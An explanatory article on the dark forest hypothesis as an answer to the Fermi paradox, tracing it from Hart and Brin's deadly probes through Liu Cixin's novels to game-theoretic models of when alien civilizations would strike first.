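# The Dark Forest Hypothesis: Cheap Interstellar Travel, Devastating Weapons and the Fermi Paradox

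## The Fermi paradox and the idea that civilizations hide

The dark forest hypothesis is one proposed explanation of why nobody on Earth has ever seen or heard from an alien civilization. It holds that civilizations may be common but keep silent, because any that reveals its position risks being destroyed by another that sees it as a threat. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, in which the universe is like a forest at night and every civilization is like an armed hunter moving through it as quietly as it can. Parts of the idea are much older than the novel.

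The hypothesis is an answer to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the reasons to expect many alien civilizations and the lack of any sign of them.

### The paradox

In 1950, over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning aliens. He never published anything on the question, and he probably would not have made the argument that now carries his name. The researcher Robert Gray reviewed the recollections of three people who were there. According to *The Fermi Question* (2015), a post on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, they indicate that Fermi doubted that anyone could travel between the stars but did not doubt that aliens might exist.

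The argument itself came 25 years later, in Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart started from an observation that he thought scientists had failed to treat as evidence because it was so plain: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He called this Fact A. Visitors may have come in the past, but none stayed to settle. If other intelligent beings existed in our galaxy, Hart reasoned, some would eventually have learned to travel between stars, settled the nearest ones, and sent out new ships from there, filling the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Since they are not here, he concluded that they most likely do not exist.

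Hart sorted the ways out of this conclusion into four kinds. Interstellar travel may be infeasible, aliens may be able to come but choose not to, they may have set out too recently to have arrived, or they may have come and left. The dark forest hypothesis is an explanation of the second kind, which Hart called "sociological". He objected that such an explanation has to cover every civilization in the galaxy at every moment since it became able to travel. If the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega cared only for spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC, that would explain why they did not visit Earth that year, but not why their descendants had the same tastes a thousand years later, or why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair all shared them. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord make the same point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), arguing that even if 99% of civilizations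 annihilated themselves, the remaining 1% would be enough for the paradox to remain.

What makes the dark forest hypothesis more interesting than the contemplative Vegans is that it contains a reply to this. Vegans who tire of contemplation simply go exploring, and sooner or later they turn up here. A hidden civilization that tires of hiding gets killed. If the killing is reliable, nobody has to assume that all aliens think alike, because the ones who think differently do not last. (If it is not reliable, Hart's objection comes straight back.)

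The other evidence, besides Fact A, is that astronomers have searched for signals and found none. This is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Radio from other stars reaches the ground most easily at frequencies from 1 to 10 gigahertz. By Gray's count in 2015, as Centauri Dreams quotes it, surveys covering much of the sky had examined 0.3 gigahertz of spectrum, and targeted searches of 800 stars had examined 2 gigahertz. Most of these surveys looked at any one spot for only minutes, so they would have missed a transmitter that switches on now and then. The lack of detections is therefore compatible with a galaxy where civilizations transmit fairly often.

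The long absence of settlers is harder to dismiss. The physicist and novelist David Brin pointed out in *Xenology*, a 1980s magazine article, that only primitive single-celled organisms lived on Earth for two billion years. A visiting crew careless with its rubbish or sewage would have been enough to change the course of evolution, even without landing colonists. Venus and Mars show no trace of anyone having made them habitable, and the asteroids look untouched.

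The dark forest hypothesis can explain the failed searches if civilizations stop broadcasting, but it can explain Fact A only if they also refrain from spreading or die when they try.

### Distance, delay and power

Astronomers measure the distances between stars in light-years, where one light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Because nothing travels faster than light, a distance in light-years is also the minimum number of years that information takes to cross it, called the light delay. The delay for Sirius, one of the nearest stars, is a little under nine years. An astronomer there observing Earth today would see it as it was in early 2018, and if she sent a greeting immediately, she would wait more than seventeen years for a reply.

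Most stars are much farther away than Sirius. A civilization that detects another sees it as it was in the past, sometimes the remote past, and whatever it sends in response, friendly or not, arrives later still. Much of the reasoning behind the dark forest depends on how the other civilization may have changed in the meantime.

The Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, ranks civilizations by the energy they use. A Type I civilization uses the energy of a planet, a Type II that of a star, and a Type III that of a whole galaxy. Humanity stands at about 0.7, according to Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015). The post also describes G-HAT, a survey that searched other galaxies for the waste heat a Type III civilization would almost certainly give off and found no such civilization. The scale matters to the dark forest hypothesis because a civilization high on it could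 build weapons that need far more energy than humanity can supply, but would also find it much harder to hide.

### Two claims under one name

In Liu's form, the dark forest hypothesis claims that a civilization should stay silent and that it should destroy any civilization it finds. Writers who use the name do not always mean both claims. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Harvey Dam (2026) uses it for the second, that a civilization that detects another should strike at once. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) uses it for the first, the strategy of hiding from others who may be hostile, and gives a different name to the strategy of going out to eliminate them.

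If civilizations attack every other civilization they detect, and the attacks work, then it is foolish to be detected. But hiding doesn't imply that attacks are common, because staying silent can be sensible even if almost no civilization would attack.

Suppose that one civilization in 10,000 destroys whatever it detects and has the means to do so. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of an academic paper by Brin, uses this proportion. If 1,000 civilizations are near enough to notice a careless transmission, and each independently has that chance of being a killer, the probability that at least one is a killer is 1 − 0.9999^1000, a little under 10%. If 10,000 are near enough, it is about 63%. At those odds, a peaceful civilization that wants to survive has a strong reason to keep quiet, even though almost all its neighbours mean no harm. These figures alone give it no reason to attack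 any of them.

A civilization that wrongly believes others would destroy it will hide as carefully as one that is right, so silence does not require that any attackers exist. But without attackers, a single civilization that did not share this fear would be free to broadcast and spread. Hiding is therefore a reasonable policy, but on its own it is a rather poor explanation of Fact A. It becomes a better explanation only if some civilization is actually destroying others.

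The second claim is much more contentious. According to Dam, a civilization that has located another can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. He compares sixteen treatments of the problem, which reach different conclusions. In some, which borrow from Cold War strategy, two parties who cannot communicate may end up at war even though neither wants it. According to others, an observer who meets one neighbour should infer that there are many more, and that something has been keeping them from attacking one another.

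### From berserkers to the dark forest

The idea of alien killers appeared in the literature before the idea that civilizations hide. In stories published from 1963 onward, the American writer Fred Saberhagen described the berserkers, enormous self-directing warships left over from a war between two alien races. Their builders had programmed them to destroy life, and they kept doing so after both races were gone.

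Machines of this sort became a serious proposal about the real galaxy once physicists started to think about probes that copy themselves. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build another of its own kind, and in 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler applied the idea to starships. In each new system, the probe would mine local material, build copies of itself, and send them on. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes Tipler as saying that the sender pays only for enough probes to be sure that one succeeds, and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species." Tipler used this to strengthen Hart's case that we are alone, since even one species that sent out such probes should have left some here. Probes of the same design could also carry weapons.

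Brin (1983) drew the connection in *The Great Silence*, a survey of all the explanations proposed by then. Brin judged them partly by a principle he called non-exclusiveness, which holds that civilizations will be diverse unless some mechanism enforces conformity. This principle turns Hart's objection into a test, and most explanations fail it. The hypothesis Brin named "deadly probes" is one that passes. A machine like Saberhagen's might get loose by accident, or a paranoid species might deliberately release self-copying probes programmed to wait for new radio traffic, home in on it and bomb the source. Brin credited the second variant to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Such a release has to happen only once in the history of the galaxy. No other species needs to be hostile or uninterested in travel, because the machines find each newcomer soon after it discovers radio.

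In the conclusion reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), Brin found only two hypotheses "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity". One was deadly probes, and the other was an "ecological holocaust", in which waves of settlers exhaust the habitable worlds and die out. He called both depressing. By the lecturer's account in *The 'Great Silence'*, he also saw that deadly probes might make surviving species cautious about leaking radio waves. Liu made the same claim, the first of his two, a quarter of a century later.

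Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) dramatized the idea with self-copying machines that eat planets and destroy the Earth. One character compares humanity to an infant lost in the woods, crying until the wolves come, which is close to the later image of a "dark forest". Not all of Bear's aliens are hostile, though. Kirkus Reviews writes that in the sequel, *Anvil of Stars* (1992), a second group of aliens, the Benefactors, gives the human survivors a ship to hunt down the Killers, under a law that obliges victims to take revenge.

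In Liu's novel *The Dark Forest*, the hero, a sociologist named Luo Ji, reasons from a few axioms about survival and finite matter. He compares the universe to a dark forest in which every civilization is a hunter, and concludes that a hunter who finds any other life, however harmless it looks, can only open fire.

### Three versions

This history includes at least three different ideas, which are easy to confuse because they all imply that we would detect no other civilizations.

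In the berserker version, the killers are machines whose makers may be extinct, and there may be no other civilizations left to hide. In *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford tells Andrews about a similar "nightmare scenario" in which, at some time in the past, one civilization decided to destroy every planet where it found life or technology.

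In another version, a few civilizations kill and the rest live in fear of them, so the galaxy may be full of civilizations that are mostly decent but all quiet. Liu's version is harsher, since killing is the sensible policy for every civilization, including the decent ones. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, accepts the first version but not the second. He thinks that hiding from one or more exterminators, an idea he finds in Brin and his contemporaries, "makes a lot of sense". He rejects Liu's further conclusion that extermination is rational for any species, which he compares to going from fearing a Hitler in space to deciding that you ought to become one.

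Smith's line matters for the physics as well as for the morals. In the berserker version, a single species has to build one probe that works, and the resources it spends hardly matter after that. A few fanatical civilizations could also force the rest to hide, even if every strike ruined whoever launched it, because fanatics do not need a good return. In Liu's version, an ordinary civilization that hates no one has to conclude that destroying a distant neighbour is better than leaving it alone. It will not conclude that if the weapon takes more resources than removing the danger is worth, arrives after the neighbour has grown too strong to kill, or leaves survivors who know where it came from. Liu's version therefore depends on whether civilizations can reach other stars quickly enough, with few enough resources, and destroy enough when they arrive, for shooting first to make sense for everyone.

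## Liu Cixin's argument, step by step

In the novel, the argument begins when Luo Ji visits the tomb of an old schoolmate and meets her mother, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie. She suggests that he take up "cosmic sociology", a subject that does not exist yet. She argues that civilizations are so far apart that their messy inner workings can't be seen, so a theorist could start from a few axioms, as Euclid did. She states two in Liu (2015), *The Dark Forest, Prologue*. The first is "Survival is the primary need of civilization", and the second is that civilization "continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant." She adds that Luo Ji will also need two concepts, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining them. He works them out over the rest of the book.

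### From survival to shooting

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Changkun Ou (2026) reconstructs the argument using game theory and takes the survival axiom to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not. Without this axiom, a civilization might accept some danger in order to learn, trade or behave decently. But the axiom does not determine how much trouble a civilization will take to avoid a small risk. Someone who would not sell her life at any price still crosses the road to buy bread. The argument needs civilizations that will take enormous trouble to avoid a small risk, so Ou makes the loss from extinction extremely large.

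The growth axiom gives civilizations a motive for conflict. If they all keep expanding and matter is finite, even those that have never met are rivals for it. Without the axiom, a civilization that stays at home with everything it needs has no obvious reason to harm anyone.

The chain of suspicion is each side's doubt about the other's intentions, which can continue indefinitely. Zhang (2024) explains in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* that A cannot tell whether B is benevolent, whether B thinks A is benevolent, what B thinks A thinks of B, and so on. Even two kind civilizations that find each other must therefore allow for the possibility that the other will shoot out of fear. Without this doubt, they could recognize each other as friends, and only the malicious would kill. The chain could not start among Liu's Trisolarans, the aliens on their way to invade Earth,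 because they display their thoughts openly to one another. When a human collaborator tells them about a wolf that dresses up as a grandmother and talks its way into a house, they cannot follow the story, because they assume the wolf would have revealed its plan by communicating with the children.

Suspicion alone would not make a strong civilization shoot a weak one, since it could watch the weak one and act later if necessary. The technological explosion makes waiting unsafe. Luo Ji points out that life on Earth is billions of years old and modern technology only about three hundred, so a civilization that looks harmless may soon overtake its observer. Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* compares the weaker party to a time bomb. The Trisolarans act on this fear. Their fleet needs four centuries to reach Earth, so they send ahead subatomic devices called sophons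 to spy on humanity and sabotage its physics research. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* describes a version that needs no sudden leap. A civilization that travels close to the speed of light ages slowly, so rivals can develop in what is a short time for the travellers. At 99.99% of light speed, one year on board is about 71 years outside.

A civilization that finds another can talk to it, leave it alone or destroy it. Talking reveals its own position to a civilization whose intentions it cannot check, and leaving the other alone gives it time to grow, so the only option left is to destroy it. LitCharts' *Dark Forest Theory Term Analysis* reproduces the passage in which the hunter must therefore fire on "an angel or a demon", since he cannot tell them apart, and on "a delicate infant", since it will grow up.

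### Why the two axioms are not enough

Retellings often omit Ye's remark that the axioms are not enough on their own. In Smith's summary, Luo Ji claims to derive everything from them. Ou proved that this can't be done by describing four situations in which both axioms hold and peace is still possible, and checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

Suppose first that each side can verify the other's intentions. For a civilization that knows the probability of being attacked is zero, waiting is better than striking. If no hostile civilizations exist at all, being detected does no harm, and revealing oneself is better than hiding.

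Enforceable agreements would also remove the reason to strike, and the enforcer need not be perfect. Suppose a strike destroys its target with probability q. A civilization that waits dies with probability q at worst, when the other side is certain to strike. A civilization that strikes dies if its own shot fails and the reply succeeds, which has probability (1 − q) × q. The difference is q², so if some arbiter destroys violators with at least that probability, waiting is the better choice whatever the other side does. For q = 0.9 the arbiter has to succeed 81% of the time, and for q = 0.5 only 25%. The novel contains a similar arrangement, in which Luo Ji stops the invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of Trisolaris. This would expose Earth too, so unknown hunters would destroy both. According to LitCharts' *The Dark Forest*, the result is a tenuous peace in which the Trisolarans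 help humanity with its technology. In Zhang's account, the peace lasts until control of the broadcast passes to a woman whom the Trisolarans judge to be only 10% likely to use it.

If defence is so much stronger than offence that strikes never succeed, striking is worse than waiting as soon as it costs anything.

The last case is frequent contact with little delay. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can keep the peace if each threatens to retaliate for ever after a single attack. The longest delay at which this works depends on their patience. Suppose that each round is worth 3 to each side if both hold back, 5 to one that strikes a restrained neighbour, and 1 if both strike. By Ou's formula, restraint is then the better choice as long as the next round counts at least half as much as the present one. A civilization that discounts the future by 1% a year can accept a round trip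 of 69 years, so its neighbour can be up to about 35 light-years away. At 0.1% a year the limit is about 345 light-years, so great patience partly overcomes the problem of distance. But the payoffs are abstract, and the threat to retaliate fails if the first attack kills everyone who could carry it out.

### Ou's five conditions

To reach Liu's conclusion, Ou adds five conditions to the axioms.

| Condition | What it assumes | What it rules out |
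|---|---|---|
| No authority | Nobody can enforce agreements between civilizations | Enforceable agreements |
| Unverifiable intentions | Peaceful and hostile civilizations can send the same messages, so messages are no evidence | Verified goodwill |
| Light delay | A question and its answer take at least two years for every light-year of distance | Frequent contact |
| Technological explosion | A civilization's power may multiply many times over before an answer arrives | Watching and waiting |
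| First-mover advantage | For some values of strike success and strike cost, shooting first improves the attacker's prospects | Overwhelming defence |

Two of the five conditions come from Liu. They are the technological explosion and the condition that intentions are unverifiable, on which the chain of suspicion rests. Ou had to add the other three. If any one of the five fails, part of the conclusion fails in at least one case.

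A message can be evidence of goodwill if a hostile sender would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted. Ou's examples are irreversible disarmament, gifts of resources and the disclosure of technology, though whether any of these would work between stars is an open question. Liu gives a more drastic example in *Death's End*, the last novel of the trilogy, where humans consider issuing a "cosmic safety notice" by slowing light around the Sun until nothing can ever leave. Every observer would see that they had locked themselves in, which might prove that they could do no harm even if they could not prove that they meant well. Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, counts this among the four main strategies of the trilogy.

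The technological explosion has two weak points. One is how likely it is. Ou shows that ordinary unpredictability is not enough to make every weak civilization a danger, because the random part of its growth must be able to take arbitrarily large values. If growth is fairly regular, large surprises are rare. Suppose that the ability to destroy its observer lies a hundredfold above the level a civilization should have reached by the time an answer arrives, and that chance typically throws its growth off by a factor of 2.7 either way. Ou's bound then puts the probability that it gets there at no more than 5%. Human history has had faster and slower periods but, as Ou notes, no instant jump across orders of magnitude. (Over long distances Liu hardly needs a jump. At a steady 2% a year, power grows a hundredfold in about 233 years, which is the round trip for a message to a star 116 light-years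 away.)

The other weak point is that a civilization can grow strong without becoming hostile. Ou's calculation of the base threat, the probability that the other side will strike regardless of what one does, includes the chance that a harmless civilization becomes able to kill. If 1% of civilizations are hostile today and 20% of the rest will become able to kill before an answer arrives, the base threat is about 21%, nearly all of it from civilizations that are not hostile today. Ou admits that this treats ability as willingness, and that the technological explosion does not imply willingness.

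### What the weapons have to do

Liu's version depends on physical conditions that he never lists among the axioms. A strike must take few resources, leave no survivors, and arrive without enough warning for the target to scatter or shoot back. Ou's first-mover advantage covers all of this in one line, but that advantage depends on engineering, and in the novels Liu provides it by inventing the right weapons.

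In *The Dark Forest*, Luo Ji tests his theory by broadcasting the position of a star called 187J3X1, about 50 light-years away, and then hibernates for about 200 years. After he wakes, according to the study guide SuperSummary, news comes that someone has destroyed the star. The weapon is a "photoid", a small object that moves so close to the speed of light that it arrives just behind any light that could reveal it, and the star explodes when it hits. The light of the explosion took 50 years to reach Earth, which leaves at most 150 years for the broadcast to reach the attacker and the weapon to reach the star. The attacker was therefore no more than about 100 light-years from its target. It also fired on the coordinates alone, without confirming that anyone lived there. A civilization would do that only if each shot took very few resources.

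In *Death's End*, humanity moves into space cities behind the giant planets, which would shield them if a photoid made the Sun explode. A low-ranking alien for whom such killings are routine work notices this and asks for a stronger weapon, which collapses the Solar System from three dimensions to two. Known physics offers no way to do this. Liu could make the attack as destructive as he liked, yet he did not kill everyone. As Zhang recounts, two women escape in a ship that travels at the speed of light, and the crews of ships that left earlier live on among the stars.

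Smith adds another unstated premise, that civilizations are hard to see unless they give themselves away.

### Whether scarcity gives anyone a reason to fight

The growth axiom has drawn the most direct criticism. The programmer Drew DeVault objects that nothing in the novel supports it and that the one civilization we know is a counterexample, since birth rates fall as people grow richer and demographers expect the world's population to level off this century. He adds that we have plenty of energy at home. His figure for humanity's consumption is about ten times too low, but even at the correct figure of about 2 × 10^13 watts, the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts is about twenty trillion times what we use.

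That room is smaller than it sounds if growth is continuous. At 2% a year, humanity would be using the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years. Capturing a second star like the Sun would then support only 35 more years of growth, which is less time than it takes to get a reply from a star more than 18 light-years away. War therefore can't sustain growth at this pace. It has to stop soon, whether or not there are other civilisations to conquer.

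The weapons also don't suit a fight over resources. A civilization short of matter and energy would not blow up a star or flatten a planetary system, and carrying resources home across light-years would take far more energy than mining its own asteroids. The most plausible quarrel over resources would be between settlers from two civilizations who want the same empty stars, which could happen only once both had spread close to each other. Liu's scenes of real scarcity are special cases too. The Trisolarans need Earth because their three suns keep wrecking their planet. In what Zhang calls the "dark battle", five human warships fleeing into deep space, each with about 2,000 people on board, turn on one another because there are not enough supplies for all of them. Unlike civilizations around separate stars, the ships are like lifeboats, close together and short of everything.

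The argument can work without the growth axiom, because fear can also lead civilizations to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to. Neither needs anything the other has. Dam likewise assumes agents that want only to survive, because survival is the one aim that anyone can safely attribute to agents that have lasted. Ou's formal model also leaves out finite matter, though Ou suggests that competition for resources may make hostility more common and so add to the fear.

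If the argument drops scarcity, something else must make at least a few civilizations dangerous, or make everyone believe that they are. Fear also does not always lead to an attack. Zhang points out that Liu's premises closely match those of neorealism, a school of international relations theory in which states seek survival, answer to no higher authority and can never be sure of one another's intentions. States have lived this way for centuries without trying to exterminate every neighbour, partly because an attack seldom destroyed the other side. Ou found that even when all five conditions hold, striking first is the safer choice only if strikes usually succeed.

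## When striking first is the better choice

Ou's game begins once two civilizations have located each other and each knows it. In *Dark Forest Theory*, each then has two options, to strike now or to wait, and five quantities describe its position:

- q is the probability of strike success, the same for both sides.
- K, the strike cost, is what launching a strike costs the attacker.
- M is the loss from extinction, which Ou takes to be extremely large.
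- r is the probability that the other side strikes.
- π is the base threat, the part of r that has nothing to do with fear.

Ou proved the strike threshold, the equilibria and the behaviour of the chain of suspicion in Lean, so anyone who rejects those results has to reject one of their assumptions.

### The strike threshold

A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike works. The chance of that is rq, so the expected loss from waiting is rqM.

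A civilization that strikes dies only if its shot fails and the reply succeeds. Its expected loss is therefore (1 − q)qM, plus the cost K, which it pays either way. Striking is better when

(1 − q)qM + K < rqM

and dividing both sides by qM gives

r > 1 − q + K/(qM).

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, r*. Its first term is the chance that one's own shot fails, and its second is the cost of the shot relative to what is at stake.

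However bad extinction is, the faintest suspicion doesn't justify striking first, because the attacker risks extinction too. A larger M increases the expected loss from extinction in the same proportion whether a civilization waits or strikes. Only the cost term shrinks, so the threshold approaches 1 − q as M grows.

Suppose that M is so large that K hardly matters, and that the base threat is 0.1. The chance of dying then depends on how well strikes work:

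| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 9% | 21% |
| Wait, and only the base threat strikes (r = 0.1) | 9% | 3% |
| Wait, and half of the others strike too (r = 0.55) | 49.5% | 16.5% |
| Wait, and everyone strikes (r = 1) | 90% | 30% |

With q = 0.9, shooting and waiting are equally dangerous at the base threat, and any further fear makes shooting safer. With q = 0.3, shooting is seven times as dangerous as waiting at the base threat, because the attacker will most likely miss and give a neighbour that meant no harm a reason to shoot. Striking first is then better only if the other side is more than 70% likely to strike.

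Since r cannot exceed 1, nobody should strike when the threshold is above 1, which happens when the cost K exceeds q²M. This limit is 81% of M for q = 0.9 but only 9% of M for q = 0.3, so the highest cost at which a strike can make sense is much lower for a civilization with poor weapons.

### Two equilibria

The value of r depends on what the other side decides, and the other side is making the same calculation. Suppose that civilizations are alike except for a share π that strikes regardless. If each expects all the others to strike, r is 1, which is above the threshold r* unless a strike uses a great many resources. Each therefore strikes, as the others expected. If each expects only the share π to strike, r is π, and as long as π is no higher than r*, the rest wait, as expected. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no civilization gains by being the only one to depart from them.

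Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. The stag is better for both, but a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate will go for the hare. In this case, mutual restraint corresponds to the stag and striking first to the hare.

To predict which equilibrium people would play, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the idea of risk dominance. An action is risk-dominant if it is the better reply when one gives even odds to the two things the other side might do. In Ou's game, even odds mean that a civilization outside the base threat strikes with probability one half, so r = π + (1 − π)/2, which is (1 + π)/2. If the cost is negligible, striking beats waiting at that r when (1 + π)/2 > 1 − q, or

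q > (1 − π)/2.

If a tenth of civilizations would strike regardless (π = 0.1), striking is the safer choice once weapons work more than 45% of the time (q > 0.45). Below that, universal striking and universal restraint are both equilibria, provided strikes use few enough resources, but restraint is safer. Both equilibria still exist between 0.45 and 0.9. Above 0.9, restraint is no longer an equilibrium, because the threat from civilizations that would strike regardless is enough to make everyone else strike too. So q = 0.9 is at the edge of the worst case, while q = 0.3 is well inside the range where a careful civilization holds its fire. The threshold is lower in a more hostile galaxy. If half of all civilizations would strike regardless, striking is safer even with weapons that work only a little more than a quarter of the time. Hiding is worthwhile even where striking is not, so with weak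 weapons civilizations would hide but hardly any would attack.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that slight ignorance can lead each side to give even odds to the other's choice, and Ou proved their result for this game. Suppose that neither side knows q exactly and each has its own estimate with a small random error. Each civilization switches from waiting to striking at some estimate. A civilization whose estimate is exactly at that point knows that the other's is equally likely to be above or below its own, so it has to give even odds to the other striking. The switching point must then be (1 − π)/2. By Dam's account, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2010) found the same criterion for two armed groups on Earth, whose peace lasts if and only if it is the risk-dominant equilibrium. The argument is weaker for aliens because both sides must share everything else in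 the model, including the value of π and the belief that the other reasons this way. Armed groups in neighbouring valleys might, but it is much less clear that two species which have never exchanged a message would.

### Where the chain of suspicion stops

In Liu's telling, the chain of suspicion grows until restraint becomes impossible. Ou writes it as a recurrence that adds to the base threat the chance that a harmless neighbour shoots out of fear:

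r₀ = π

rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π) × F(rₙ)

Here F(r) is the fraction of harmless civilizations for which a probability r of being attacked is reason enough to shoot. Each round of reasoning puts the latest estimate of the danger into F to get a new one.

Setting F(r) = r, so that a 19% fear makes 19% of harmless civilizations shoot, assumes that strike thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Some harmless civilizations would then kill on almost no suspicion. Neither Liu's axioms nor Ou's five conditions imply this. Under this assumption, with π = 0.1, the estimates run 0.1, 0.19, 0.27 and so on, pass 0.9 after 21 rounds, and approach certainty. They approach certainty for any base threat above zero, which is the result Liu's argument needs. Ou's essay originally reasoned this way, but the revision of September 2026 withdrew the claim.

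If civilizations are alike, they all have the same threshold r*, and the chain stops immediately if π is at or below it. With q = 0.3, for example, the threshold is 70%, so a 10% fear makes no one shoot. Everyone knows this, so a second round of doubt adds nothing to the first. If π is above r*, as with q = 0.95 and a threshold of 5%, every civilization shoots at the first step and the estimate jumps to 1.

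If thresholds differ, the chain can also stop partway. Suppose that π = 0.1, that 20% of the non-hostile civilizations are jumpy and shoot at any fear above 0.05, and that the rest need a fear above 0.5. The first round raises the estimate to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which isn't enough to make the others shoot, so it stays there. If half of the non-hostile civilizations are jumpy, the first round gives 0.55, the others start shooting too, and the next round gives 1. The outcome depends on how many civilizations would shoot at a given level of fear, not on the number of levels of "what A thinks B thinks". For a civilization that reasons as in Ou's model, the decision to shoot at a given level of fear depends mainly on how well strikes work.

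### When only one side has seen the other

In the game, the two civilizations have found each other. Liu's hunters usually find someone who doesn't know they are there, and Ou's simulations suggest that this difference matters a good deal.

In the first simulation, a hundred civilizations sit at random positions on a map, and newcomers copy the habits of survivors, including whether to strike whatever they find. With 10% of civilizations hostile and q = 0.7, well above the 0.45 at which striking becomes the safer reply, the share of non-hostile civilizations that struck whatever they found still fell to 2% or less in all twelve runs. Detection was rarely mutual, so most victims had not noticed their attacker and posed no immediate danger to it. Failed strikes and exposure did strikers more harm than the occasional prevented attack spared them. Striking survived only when 30% of civilizations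 were hostile, strikes succeeded 95% of the time and no bystander could see them.

The second simulation is closer to the novel. Civilizations appear at random times, grow, occasionally become five times as capable in a single step, and decide by Ou's formulas, which he extended to one-sided sightings and unequal strength. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68% of those they found that were a fifth their size or smaller, 1% of their equals, and none that were larger. These strikes did not depend on hostile civilizations being present, since the median share of finds that non-hostile civilizations struck was 36% with them and 37% without. Without the sudden jumps in capability, the median was 18%. Only about 13% of newcomers lasted a hundred steps, and most newcomers died before they had found anyone.

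A small change to the algebra explains why the young fare so badly. Suppose that the neighbour's reply today would kill with probability q₀, but that its strike, once it has grown up, would kill with probability q. Striking now costs (1 − q)q₀M + K and waiting costs rqM, so striking is better when

r > (1 − q)q₀/q + K/(qM).

If the neighbour is still a radio-age planet that cannot strike back, q₀ is zero and only the cost term remains. A missed strike then carries no risk of retaliation, so even a very small chance that the neighbour will later develop and attack makes striking first the better choice. If K is 0.05% of M, as in Ou's second simulation, and q is 0.9, that chance need only exceed about 1 in 1,800. If K is 5% of M, it must exceed 1 in 18. When Ou raised the cost to that level, the share of discoveries that ended in a first strike fell from 36% to 1%.

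So Liu's argument is stronger for the "delicate infant" than for two equals, provided that strikes take very few resources and the attacker can shoot again. If the first shot misses and the survivors catch up before a second arrives, they can reply at full strength, and the threshold goes back up to 1 − q plus the cost term. Ou chose the settings of both simulations and ran each twelve times, so they show how the reasoning can play out but don't measure how often it does.

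### What other models assume

The idea that fear alone could make two civilizations shoot is older than Ou's version. In *A Game of Stars* (2018), Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis called it a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. According to Dam, they started from a two-player game of the Cold War, in which war between the United States and the Soviet Union is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and extended it informally to first contact. They added that the conclusion that we ought to strike first "might be premature".

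Kuusela and Roy (2024) summarize the two reasons behind this argument in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*. Species with no shared context may never learn to translate each other's messages, and sufficiently advanced civilizations seem likely to find devastating weapons easy to build. The second reason is a high q in Ou's terms. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis assume a high q, so their argument cannot be evidence for it.

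Kuusela and Roy simulate the trap with two civilizations on a square map. Each has a technology level that rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and determines how far it can see and shoot. At each step one of them, chosen at random, may attack, hide or do nothing. An attack always destroys a weaker target within reach and always fails against a stronger one. Distance limits which targets a civilization can reach but causes no delay, so an attacker never has to rely on old information about its target. They assume that weapons take negligible resources to build and that the penalty for attacking is mostly moral.

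When civilizations had no moral objection to attacking, a strong one that might be overtaken always attacked. Kuusela and Roy then gave each civilization a mild reluctance to kill, treating a rival's destruction as a tenth as bad as its own. A civilization that assumed its rival acted at random still attacked, and did so more often the surer it was of being overtaken. A civilization that assumed its rival could reason never attacked, because it recognized that a rival that had overtaken it would have nothing to fear from it and so no reason to act against its own reluctance to kill. This extra layer of reasoning about the rival made peace easier, the reverse of its effect in Liu's chain.

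The trap returned when each side gave a 50% chance to the other having no such reluctance. The strong civilization then attacked in up to about 23% of runs, nearly always when it was fairly sure that the other would overtake it. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points either way, so the figure means little. Still, the contrast with no attacks fits Ou's result that doubts about intentions matter when the base threat is high enough to act on. The simulation also assumes that a strike against a weaker civilization always succeeds, which favours shooting first as much as possible.

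*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses several of Liu's situations as separate games. In one, which Dam describes, many civilizations know a planet's position and any of them can attack it anonymously. Each wants the planet destroyed but would rather another civilization did it, which makes the game a volunteer's dilemma. As the number of civilizations grows, the probability that at least one strikes tends to 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of a strike and v is the value of having the planet destroyed.

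Suppose c is a tenth of v. A civilization will leave its choice to chance only if striking and holding back are equally good. It gains from striking only if nobody else strikes, so the probability that nobody else does must equal c/v, or 10%. If there are a hundred others, each strikes with a probability of only about 2.3%, but the chance that at least one does and destroys the exposed planet is about 90%.

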